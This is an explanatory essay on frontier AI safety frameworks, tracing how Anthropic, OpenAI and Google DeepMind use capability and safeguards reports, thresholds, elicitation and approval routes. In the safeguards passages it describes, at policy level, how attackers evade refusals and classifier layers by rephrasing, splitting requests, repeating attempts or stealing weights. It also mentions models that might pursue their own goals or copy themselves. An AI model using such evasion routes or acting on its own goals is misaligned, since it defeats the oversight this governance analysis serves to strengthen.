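# Separate capability reports and safeguards reports in frontier AI safety frameworks

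## What frontier safety frameworks are and what they assess

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. The usual worries are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that no one could oversee it.

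METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as a voluntary practice. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

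A company with a frontier safety framework must judge how dangerous a new model's abilities are and whether the protections around it are good enough. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require a separate internal document for each judgement. OpenAI adopted the same pair of documents in April 2025, while Google DeepMind built its process around a structured argument for safety. Anthropic, which had introduced the separation, replaced its two documents with a single Risk Report in February 2026.

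### The if-then rule

The central rule of a frontier safety framework is that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The company sets this level, called a capability threshold, in advance.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area of risk. A model that reaches the High threshold may not be released to customers until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning, using tests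 designed to flag a model before it reached a threshold.

The conditional form spares a company from guessing when a danger will arise, and it places no requirements on harmless models. It also makes a promise easy to give while the condition is far from being met. When OpenAI wrote the 2025 version of its framework, it had no model at a Critical level, and its rule for that level was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designated the company's Astra model as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

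The "then" in an if-then commitment is not always a requirement to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. In 2024, Google DeepMind allowed itself either to pause or to add further protocols, such as more precise tests, if a model advanced faster than the preparations for it. According to GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause whenever it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company declines to promise that it will follow those recommendations on its own.

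Even under a strict version of the rule, people have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, usually on incomplete evidence and with a launch date approaching.

### The terms, through one biological example

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each set a threshold for models that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic's covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording was similar but used the term "non-expert". OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, where "counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. If testers instead compared each model only with the one before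 it, every release might add a little help and none might ever cross the threshold.

These definitions depend on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which none of the three companies quantifies. Testers can therefore use test scores only as proxies for a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand. A model that passes them may have reached the capability threshold, and the company then decides whether it has by considering all the available evidence, including how far it trusts the tests.

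Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers still don't know what it would tell someone who got round the refusal. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If it planned to release the model for anyone to download, it would also train the model further for the task, because outsiders could do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

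Elicitation can also fall short because testers leave out basic techniques. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked such techniques, including having the model reason step by step and sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. But a low score is little evidence of low capability unless one knows how hard the testers tried to elicit it.

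If the tests suggest that the model gives amateurs real help, the company still has to estimate inherent risk, which is the risk the model would pose without safeguards. This depends on how much the model helps, how many people would try, and what obstacles they would still face, such as finding materials and working competently in a laboratory. The corresponding term in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was pre-mitigation risk, which is perhaps clearer.

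Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk. Some, called deployment measures, limit what people can do with the product. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), watches for suspicious patterns of use and bans offenders. It can also loosen the restrictions for customers it has vetted, such as a laboratory with a legitimate need.

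None of them helps much if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief can run the weights on private machines, where the company has no classifiers and cannot monitor their use. Google DeepMind pointed out in 2024 that a thief may also be able to remove the refusals trained into the model. Securing the weights is therefore a separate task, which includes limiting which employees can access them, requiring more than one person to approve access, and logging what everyone does. Google DeepMind's first framework graded this security from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which people generally cannot access the weights at all. OpenAI usually calls these measures "security controls" and reserves "safeguards" for the rest, but in the broader usage both are safeguards, and OpenAI requires both in the case of the amateur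 weapon-maker.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Someone may find a new jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that defeats its refusals), a banned user may return under another name, or someone may steal the model's weights. No company expects to reduce this risk to zero, so each needs a standard for how low is low enough. OpenAI's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights.

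A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. If another company's model already gives the amateur the same help, the marginal risk may be small even where the residual risk is not. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards on this ground, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic also allows for this argument, but requires its board to approve the decision.

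A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the biological example, the main claim might be that offering the model through the company's own app will not make an amateur attack significantly more likely. OpenAI lists several claims that could support such a conclusion, though it does not call this a safety case: that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The first might be supported by the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, and the second by records of how quickly staff act on alerts.

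Gaps are easier to see in an argument than in a bundle of test results. For example, if nobody has examined how well the company protects the model's weights, the main claim does not follow, even if the classifiers performed well. However, the company writes the argument about its own product, and even a well-constructed argument can rest on a poor test.

### Who decides, and on which documents

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework did not name a final decision-maker.

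So at Anthropic and OpenAI, the person who accepts the remaining risk also runs the business that stands to gain from the launch. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without its advisory group. What these people read before deciding is therefore important, and three kinds of document are easy to confuse.

The framework is public and general, and the company writes it before it knows how any particular model will perform. In the biological example, it contains the threshold for helping amateurs and the kind of safeguards required when a model reaches that threshold.

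An internal report covers a particular model or release and is written for the people who must make decisions about it. It would contain the model's results on the biological tests, any reasons to distrust them, and the known weak points of the safeguards. The capability and safeguards reports at Anthropic and OpenAI are internal reports. At OpenAI they go to the Safety Advisory Group, and other employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation.

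A system card is a public document that a company releases with a model to describe the model's tests and safety measures. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk area and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also commits to describing the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Google DeepMind publishes its fuller results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards.

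Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since a precise list of the gaps in a biological filter would help people who want to misuse the model. But readers of a system card see the company's account of the evidence, not the documents its leaders used to make their decision. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether the company left something out for safety or because doing so was convenient.

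Anthropic's newer Risk Report falls on both sides of this division, because it goes to the chief executive for approval and the company also publishes it with redactions. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model; one example is its August *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a confusingly similarly named document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI still bases its handling of severe risks on the Preparedness Framework.

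The frameworks keep changing. On 2 December 2026, the newest version on Anthropic's policy page was 3.4, from July (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI's framework is due for replacement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic adopts its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
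| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic adopts version 2.0, with Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2, with Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports |
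| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic adopts version 3.0, with Risk Reports |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.1 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic adopts version 3.4 |
| 18 August 2026 | Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra as its first model at a Critical threshold |

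## Anthropic's Capability Report and Safeguards Report of October 2024

Anthropic introduced the two reports in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The policy's glossary defined a Capability Report as a document "attesting that a model is sufficiently far from each of the relevant Capability Thresholds", meaning that its existing protections were still appropriate. A Safeguards Report attested that a model's safeguards met a given standard, and described their design, the plans for putting them in place and the evidence that they would work.

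Both definitions assume the report's conclusion, so each report was in effect a request for permission. The staff who wrote a Capability Report had to argue that a model was not close to doing certain dangerous things, rather than give a neutral account of what it could do. If they could not argue this, they had nothing that met the definition. Likewise, the writers of a Safeguards Report had to argue that the safeguards were good enough.

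Anthropic called its standards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In October 2024 all its models were at ASL-2, the baseline, which required only enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was the next level. Each level had a Deployment Standard, which covered the use of a model by customers and employees, and a Security Standard, which covered theft of the model's weights.

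### The 2023 policy

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic used "ASL" for two different things. According to a footnote, the term referred mainly to a set of safety measures, but the company also defined an "ASL-3 model" as one with certain dangerous abilities.

The 2024 version ended this double use. Anthropic kept "ASL" for the safety measures, called the dangerous ability a Capability Threshold, and called the measures it triggered the Required Safeguards. The company could now match particular protections to particular abilities. A model that could help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both ASL-3 standards. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. It also expected to require stronger security and an affirmative case about the risk of the model pursuing goals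 of its own.

Anthropic already distinguished capability tests from safeguards tests in 2023. It classed a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities and ignored any refusals trained into it, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly train those away for less than 1% of the original training cost. Before a release, outside experts were to attack the model with its refusals and misuse detection switched on. The company did not yet require a document for each assessment.

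The 2023 policy also relied more on numbers. Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to design the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model just below the trigger could therefore increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point.

The trigger for autonomous abilities was a success rate of at least 50% on tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. If a test triggered before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could resume only after writing new tests and amending the policy.

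In 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold margin because it judged the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure. It also replaced its reliance on tests chosen in advance with the affirmative case. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger far too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

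### What a Capability Report had to show

Anthropic did not write a Capability Report for every model. Its staff first did a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute was at least four times higher, judging by automated tests in the relevant areas of risk, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Models that did not meet it were not tested further unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a full assessment, which the officer could do at any time.

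If a company doubles the computation used in initial training and finds methods that make each unit of it twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic had no comparable measure for improvements made after initial training, such as better prompting or tools, so it counted months instead.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who compares AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out a gap in this schedule. Anthropic had only promised to run the preliminary assessment "routinely". If it ran one after five and a half months and another after seven and a half, it could go well past six months without a full assessment. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already amounted to a six-month rule. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention, but wanted a sentence that people could hold the company to.

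In a full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques available to a moderately resourced group. The claim therefore also covered the months after the tests, when someone might improve the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or steal it and improve it elsewhere.

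The staff had to support this claim in four ways:

- Threat models: They had to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and most serious threats. This meant working out who might attack, by what route, and which missing ability was holding the attackers back. They also had to argue that no threat they had left untested carried a substantial amount of risk.
- Evaluations: Their tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. A low score was not enough by itself. The staff had to explain it and check that it came from the model's limits and not from a badly designed test.
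- Elicitation: They had to demonstrate that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results out of the model, even with resources from which one could extrapolate to a realistic attacker. They tested versions without refusals or other safety mechanisms, since an attacker might have a jailbreak or stolen weights.
- Forecasting: They had to estimate how likely it was that further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next full assessment.

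The forecasts look like the weakest part, because Anthropic called them informal, yet a claim about the next six months depends heavily on them. The demand about untested threats is also difficult to meet, because nobody can list dangers they haven't thought of.

One way for a model to reach the AI research threshold was to be able to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. To rule the threshold out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company had not yet set a threshold for cyberattacks, but it promised to consult experts and run specialised tests, before or after deployment, and to record notable results alongside its Capability Reports.

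The other way to reach the AI research threshold was to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic did quantify. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in a single year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

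The figure is uncertain because, as Stein-Perlman objected, companies have to infer effective compute from benchmark scores, which are noisy. Also, by the time a company has observed a 1,000-fold rise over a whole year, the current rate of progress will be higher than that.

If the staff could not make the required case, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company and was meant to make weak evidence lead to more protection, but how well it worked depended on how strictly Anthropic judged its own case. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that there could be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, became the first such model.

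### What a Safeguards Report had to show

Once a model needed ASL-3 protection, Anthropic had to show that the protection worked. It wrote a separate Safeguards Report for each standard that applied, so a model past the weapons threshold needed one for deployment and one for security. Overall, the deployment safeguards had to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and the security safeguards had to keep the weights "highly protected" against most attackers. Anthropic listed seven criteria for deployment and four for security.

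| Standard | Criterion | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Threat modelling | Map the ways in which an attacker could use the system to cause a catastrophe |
| Deployment | Defence in depth | Build several layers, each meant to catch attempts that get past the others |
| Deployment | Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently |
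| Deployment | Rapid remediation | Show that staff will find and fix jailbreaks before these meaningfully add to the danger |
| Deployment | Monitoring | State beforehand what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly |
| Deployment | Trusted users | Set conditions for giving vetted users a less restricted version, and show that other controls make up for it |
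| Deployment | Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms |
| Security | Threat modelling | Work out who might try to steal the weights and how, using established methods |
| Security | Security frameworks | Match or exceed industry standards on access, supply chains, monitoring and staffing |
| Security | Audits | Plan independent checks and expert attacks, and report the findings to management |
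| Security | Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms |

The red-teaming criterion allowed occasional failures. It required that attackers be unlikely to consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. Anthropic set no number of testing hours and no pass mark, reasoning that the right pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly the company could detect and fix a jailbreak. That seems sensible, but it means the criteria were not independent. Someone had to judge how far good monitoring could make up for a filter that sometimes failed.

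The plans that Anthropic published on the same day, which it described as non-binding, give an example of these layers. Classifiers would check each question and answer as the model wrote. A cheap model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, would then scan conversations more slowly and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If someone still found a jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers against it or adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. An attacker would have to get past every layer, but a company that releases its weights for download loses most of them. Anthropic noted that such a release might make the red-teaming criterion difficult or impossible to pass.

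The Security Standard covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded attacks by states that specifically targeted Anthropic and by about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. One of the few numbers left in the criteria was the share of employees the company expected to need for security or closely related work, which was 5 to 10%.

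Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because, it wrote, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The case for the security measures therefore relied on a finding about capabilities. If the model turned out to be useful to a state weapons programme, ASL-3 security would not be enough, however well the company had implemented it.

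Anthropic later shortened the list. The 2024 text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the employees that the Security Standard had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so a Safeguards Report written after that date had to show protection against fewer insiders.

### The approval route

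Both reports went through the same internal review. Staff compiled each report, added recommendations on deployment and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether it adequately supported its conclusions and resolved any questions about the release. If they chose to proceed, Anthropic required them first to share their decision, the report and any comments on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

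The board and the Trust therefore heard about a release in advance, but Anthropic did not need their consent to proceed. The board's formal power was over the policy itself, since it had to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. In the section on safeguards decisions, Anthropic promised to send both bodies "the underlying Capability Report", but according to the glossary they received both kinds of report. The discrepancy is probably a copying error, because the passage is nearly identical to the one on capability decisions.

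The process included feedback from inside and outside the company, generally to improve later assessments, but for "high-stakes issues" the executives would "likely" ask for it before they decided. Anthropic also promised summaries of the reports to ordinary staff, fuller versions to a smaller group of employees, and public summaries when it deployed a model.

The Responsible Scaling Officer was also an insider. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) names Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, as the successor to Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer.

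The executives had to reapprove ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. This makes sense because attackers learn, and a filter that works one year may not work the next. If Anthropic could not make the case for its safeguards, it had to restrict both the release of the model and the training of stronger ones.

### The deployment rule

The two reports fit together in a rule that one can write as a line of logic. Let *Far from ASL-3* mean that Anthropic has shown the model to be far enough below the thresholds that call for ASL-3 safeguards, and let *Far from ASL-4* mean the same for the next set of thresholds. Let *Safeguards met* mean that Anthropic has shown that the ASL-3 safeguards it needs are in place. Then:

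**May deploy = Far from ASL-3 OR (Safeguards met AND Far from ASL-4)**

In 2024, an ordinary model needed only a Capability Report. A more dangerous model also needed a Safeguards Report and what Anthropic called a follow-up capability assessment. ASL-3 safeguards were designed only for dangers up to a certain level, and the follow-up assessment checked that the model did not exceed it. This assessment had the same four parts as the original one.

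The rule depends on what Anthropic has shown about a model, not on what is true of it. A harmless model that is hard to test would therefore need the stronger safeguards, while a dangerous model would avoid them if its Capability Report were persuasive but mistaken.

In October 2024, Anthropic had not yet defined any thresholds for ASL-4. It promised to add them and to test against them before it deployed a model that needed ASL-3. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, of March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into two levels.

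The rule also had an exception for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were simpler or faster to put in place. These could include blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic set no time limit on them. If these measures also failed, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, although it expected this would rarely be necessary.

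The condition for training was looser than the one for deployment. Anthropic could continue training models at least as capable as the one in question as long as it met the Security Standard, even if the Deployment Standard was not ready. The Security Standard still applied because a model can be stolen before customers have access to it.

### Why Anthropic introduced the reports

In the change log, Anthropic said it expected that "aggregating all the available evidence about model capabilities" would give decision-makers a more complete picture of the overall risk and make it easier to get feedback on its work. It did not explain why capabilities and safeguards should be assessed separately. The separation seems to have followed from the structure of the policy, which already had one test for dangerous capabilities and another for safeguards.

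Anthropic wrote in its announcement that procedures common in high-reliability industries, such as safety case methodologies, had inspired the way it documented both assessments. The influence is clearest in the 2024 policy's requirement that someone make an affirmative case, in writing, that a model belonged at its level. Under the 2023 policy, a model stayed at its level unless a test indicated otherwise.

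Anthropic had already been writing something like a Capability Report. On the day it published the new policy, it also published a review of its first year under the old one. The review mentioned "our internal Capability Report", in which the company had recorded the weaknesses of its latest tests. The 2024 policy therefore made an existing practice mandatory, at least for capabilities.

In the review, Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls. It had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests and had finished its most recent round of testing three days late. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

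Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case, but two of its remedies relaxed the requirements. It extended the three-month interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush, and it dropped the sixfold margin because it did not know how to measure that margin with confidence. One lesson it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

The shortfall in elicitation is harder to dismiss. Stein-Perlman did not believe Anthropic's assurance that the effect was probably small, and quoted the company's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, a model from earlier in 2024, in which Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. An employee who had worked on the policy then said that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have made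 a difference.

That is a reasonable defence for an early model, and Stein-Perlman also thought it unlikely that the model would have crossed a threshold. But the defence depends entirely on how far the model was from the threshold, and in at least one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to measure that. The defence also weakens with each new model, as the distance shrinks.

### Criticism of the 2024 revision

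Much of the criticism was that Anthropic had given itself more discretion. A member of SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. The main example was the autonomy threshold, which had been a 50% success rate on a set of tasks and was now the ability to automate a researcher's job or speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic would decide later how to show that a model fell short of the new threshold. The critic saw a similar change in the safeguards, where goals had replaced lists of specific measures. Outsiders had to trust Anthropic to judge itself strictly, even when competitors were catching up.

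Stein-Perlman checked each part of this charge and agreed with only some of it. The AI research threshold was much higher than the old autonomy threshold, but the weapons threshold had hardly changed. The deployment standard was somewhat weaker, and the security standard was about as strong as before, though vague in both versions.

Comparing the two autonomy thresholds is not quite fair, because they concern different abilities. In 2023 Anthropic looked for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. By 2024 it had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protection, so it demoted the ability to a "checkpoint", a level at which it would test further and prepare stronger safeguards. One can disagree with that decision, but Anthropic changed its mind about the danger and did not just adopt a vaguer way of measuring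 it.

The old number was also less precise than it seemed. In 2023 Anthropic listed only five tasks, and described them as examples and placeholders. Another reader pointed out under Stein-Perlman's post that five tasks are a poor sample. A model must pass three of them to trigger the threshold. If each task is an independent draw, a model that can pass exactly half of all tasks of this kind has an even chance of falling short, and one that can pass 60% would still fall short about a third of the time.

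Stein-Perlman had originally made a harsher accusation, that Anthropic had wrongly described the old threshold as a mere early warning in its report on Claude 3 Opus. He withdrew it and apologised after a discussion with the Anthropic employee and the other reader. If someone who studies these policies closely could misread the old threshold, it was probably less clear than its defenders remembered.

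Stein-Perlman also changed position on safeguards, after the new security standard had at first seemed to contain themes rather than commitments. Another commenter replied that the standard was more specific about what mattered, namely which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it had to check that it could. Stein-Perlman came to agree, because nobody yet knew which measures would work best and a company that committed to a fixed list might waste effort on the wrong ones. In this view, however, a commitment to goals was strong only if outsiders audited it.

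This seems to me the strongest criticism. A flexible standard is only as strict as the people who apply it, who in this case were the chief executive and another co-founder. They did have to rule on a written argument, which left a record that the board and the Trust could read. However, Anthropic did not require the argument's writers to be independent of the two executives, who did not need anyone else's agreement to make the final decision.

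An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation was yet able to carry out such an audit. A METR staff member disagreed, saying that METR was short of people but that the bigger obstacle was how little access and information companies were willing to give. Both could be right, since an auditor has little reason to hire people for work that companies will not let it do.

SaferAI's later ratings were no less critical. In July 2025 it scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI found no company, including Anthropic, close to having strong risk management. These ratings covered whole frameworks and did not assess the two reports specifically.

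The 2024 policy provided for one outside check, a third-party review that Anthropic would commission about once a year to assess whether it had followed its main procedures. The review would not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff had written a Capability Report and sent it to the board but would not judge whether the report's argument was sound.

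## Why capabilities and safeguards are assessed separately

OpenAI came closest to publishing a reason for assessing capabilities and safeguards separately, six months after Anthropic introduced its two reports. OpenAI had planned to measure safeguards with the same tests it used for capabilities, but abandoned that method.

### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned a scorecard covering four areas of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. In each area a model would get a pre-mitigation score, for the version without safeguards, and a post-mitigation score, for the version with them. Each score could be low, medium, high or critical.

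For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI would test the model with prompts tailored to the task, and would also test versions it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it would repeat the tests on a version with the safety measures in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights.

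Suppose a model could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended software without human help, a capability that counted as high. OpenAI could release the model if safety training made it refuse enough test tasks to lower its score to medium.

In the change log of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI called re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and promised a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. It did not say what the flaw was, but it wrote elsewhere in the log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This suggests the flaw was that a safeguard could get credit under the old method only if it made the model look less capable.

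Some safeguards do not change a model's answers, so they do not affect its test scores. In 2023, for example, OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a mitigation, but a model gets the same score whether anyone can use it or only vetted laboratories can.

The method has a worse problem with refusals, which do change the score. Capability tests use direct requests for dangerous help, so a model trained to refuse such requests will score poorly. But a real attacker who meets a refusal will rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or search for a jailbreak online. The post-mitigation score can therefore measure only how much the model helps people who give up after a refusal.

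### Two models with the same score

An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Let *u* be the share of dangerous tasks that a model completes without safeguards, and let *b* be the share of those successes that the safeguards block. Then:

**Observed score = u(1 − b)**

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without safeguards (*u*) | 5% | 80% |
| Share blocked (*b*) | 0% | 93.75% |
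| Observed score | 5% | 5% |
| Observed score after an attack halves *b* | 5% | 42.5% |
| Score after a thief removes the safeguards | 5% | 80% |

Models A and B both have an observed score of 5%, but Model A is weak and has no safeguards, while Model B is dangerous and its safeguards happen to be working. Without safeguards, Model B would score 80% (*u*), and its safeguards reduce that score by 93.75% (*b*), leaving 5%. If someone finds a jailbreak that halves *b* to 46.875%, Model B's score rises to 80% × 53.125%, or 42.5%, while Model A's stays at 5%. In general, when *b* falls, the observed score rises by *u* times the fall, so the same safeguard failure does more damage when the model is more capable.

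OpenAI's scorecard would have shown the difference between the two models, because it also had a column for the pre-mitigation score. Readers can calculate *b* from the two scores. For Model B, it is 1 − 5/80, or 93.75%. But this is only the share of the test's own requests that the safeguards blocked, so it doesn't show how well they would withstand an attack. An attacker might get past them just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 6.25% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

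OpenAI did intend to test the safeguarded model under the "worst known case", which could have included jailbreaks. But looking for jailbreaks is red-teaming rather than repeating a capability test, and red-teaming is one of the methods OpenAI listed in 2025 for assessing safeguards.

It is therefore still reasonable to test a safeguarded model, as long as the testers try to defeat the safeguards. Google DeepMind tests safeguarded models, and its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts these tests as evidence if the refusal rate and the resistance to jailbreaks together imply a substantially lower risk.

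The formula is crude because it treats every task as equally dangerous and every block as random. If the few answers that get through include the one step an amateur could not manage alone, the 5% figure understates the danger of Model B, even before anyone attacks it.

### The argument for separation

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set out a full argument for assessing capabilities and safeguards separately, but a reader can reconstruct one from four premises. The companies state some of these premises, and the reader has to infer the rest from their procedures.

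Both companies say they test capabilities and safeguards on different versions of a model. They test capabilities on a version that rarely or never refuses requests. For safeguards, Anthropic required red-teaming of "generally accessible systems", meaning the product that customers would use.

The two kinds of test also need different people. A biologist who can judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen may not be good at jailbreaking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company might test its safeguards. The company hires red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure they own no shares in it. Each tester's result is a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent on evasion, rather than a score like that from a biology test.

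This premise is hard to dispute, but it shows only that two sets of tests are needed. A company could still report the results of both in one document, as Anthropic has done since February 2026.

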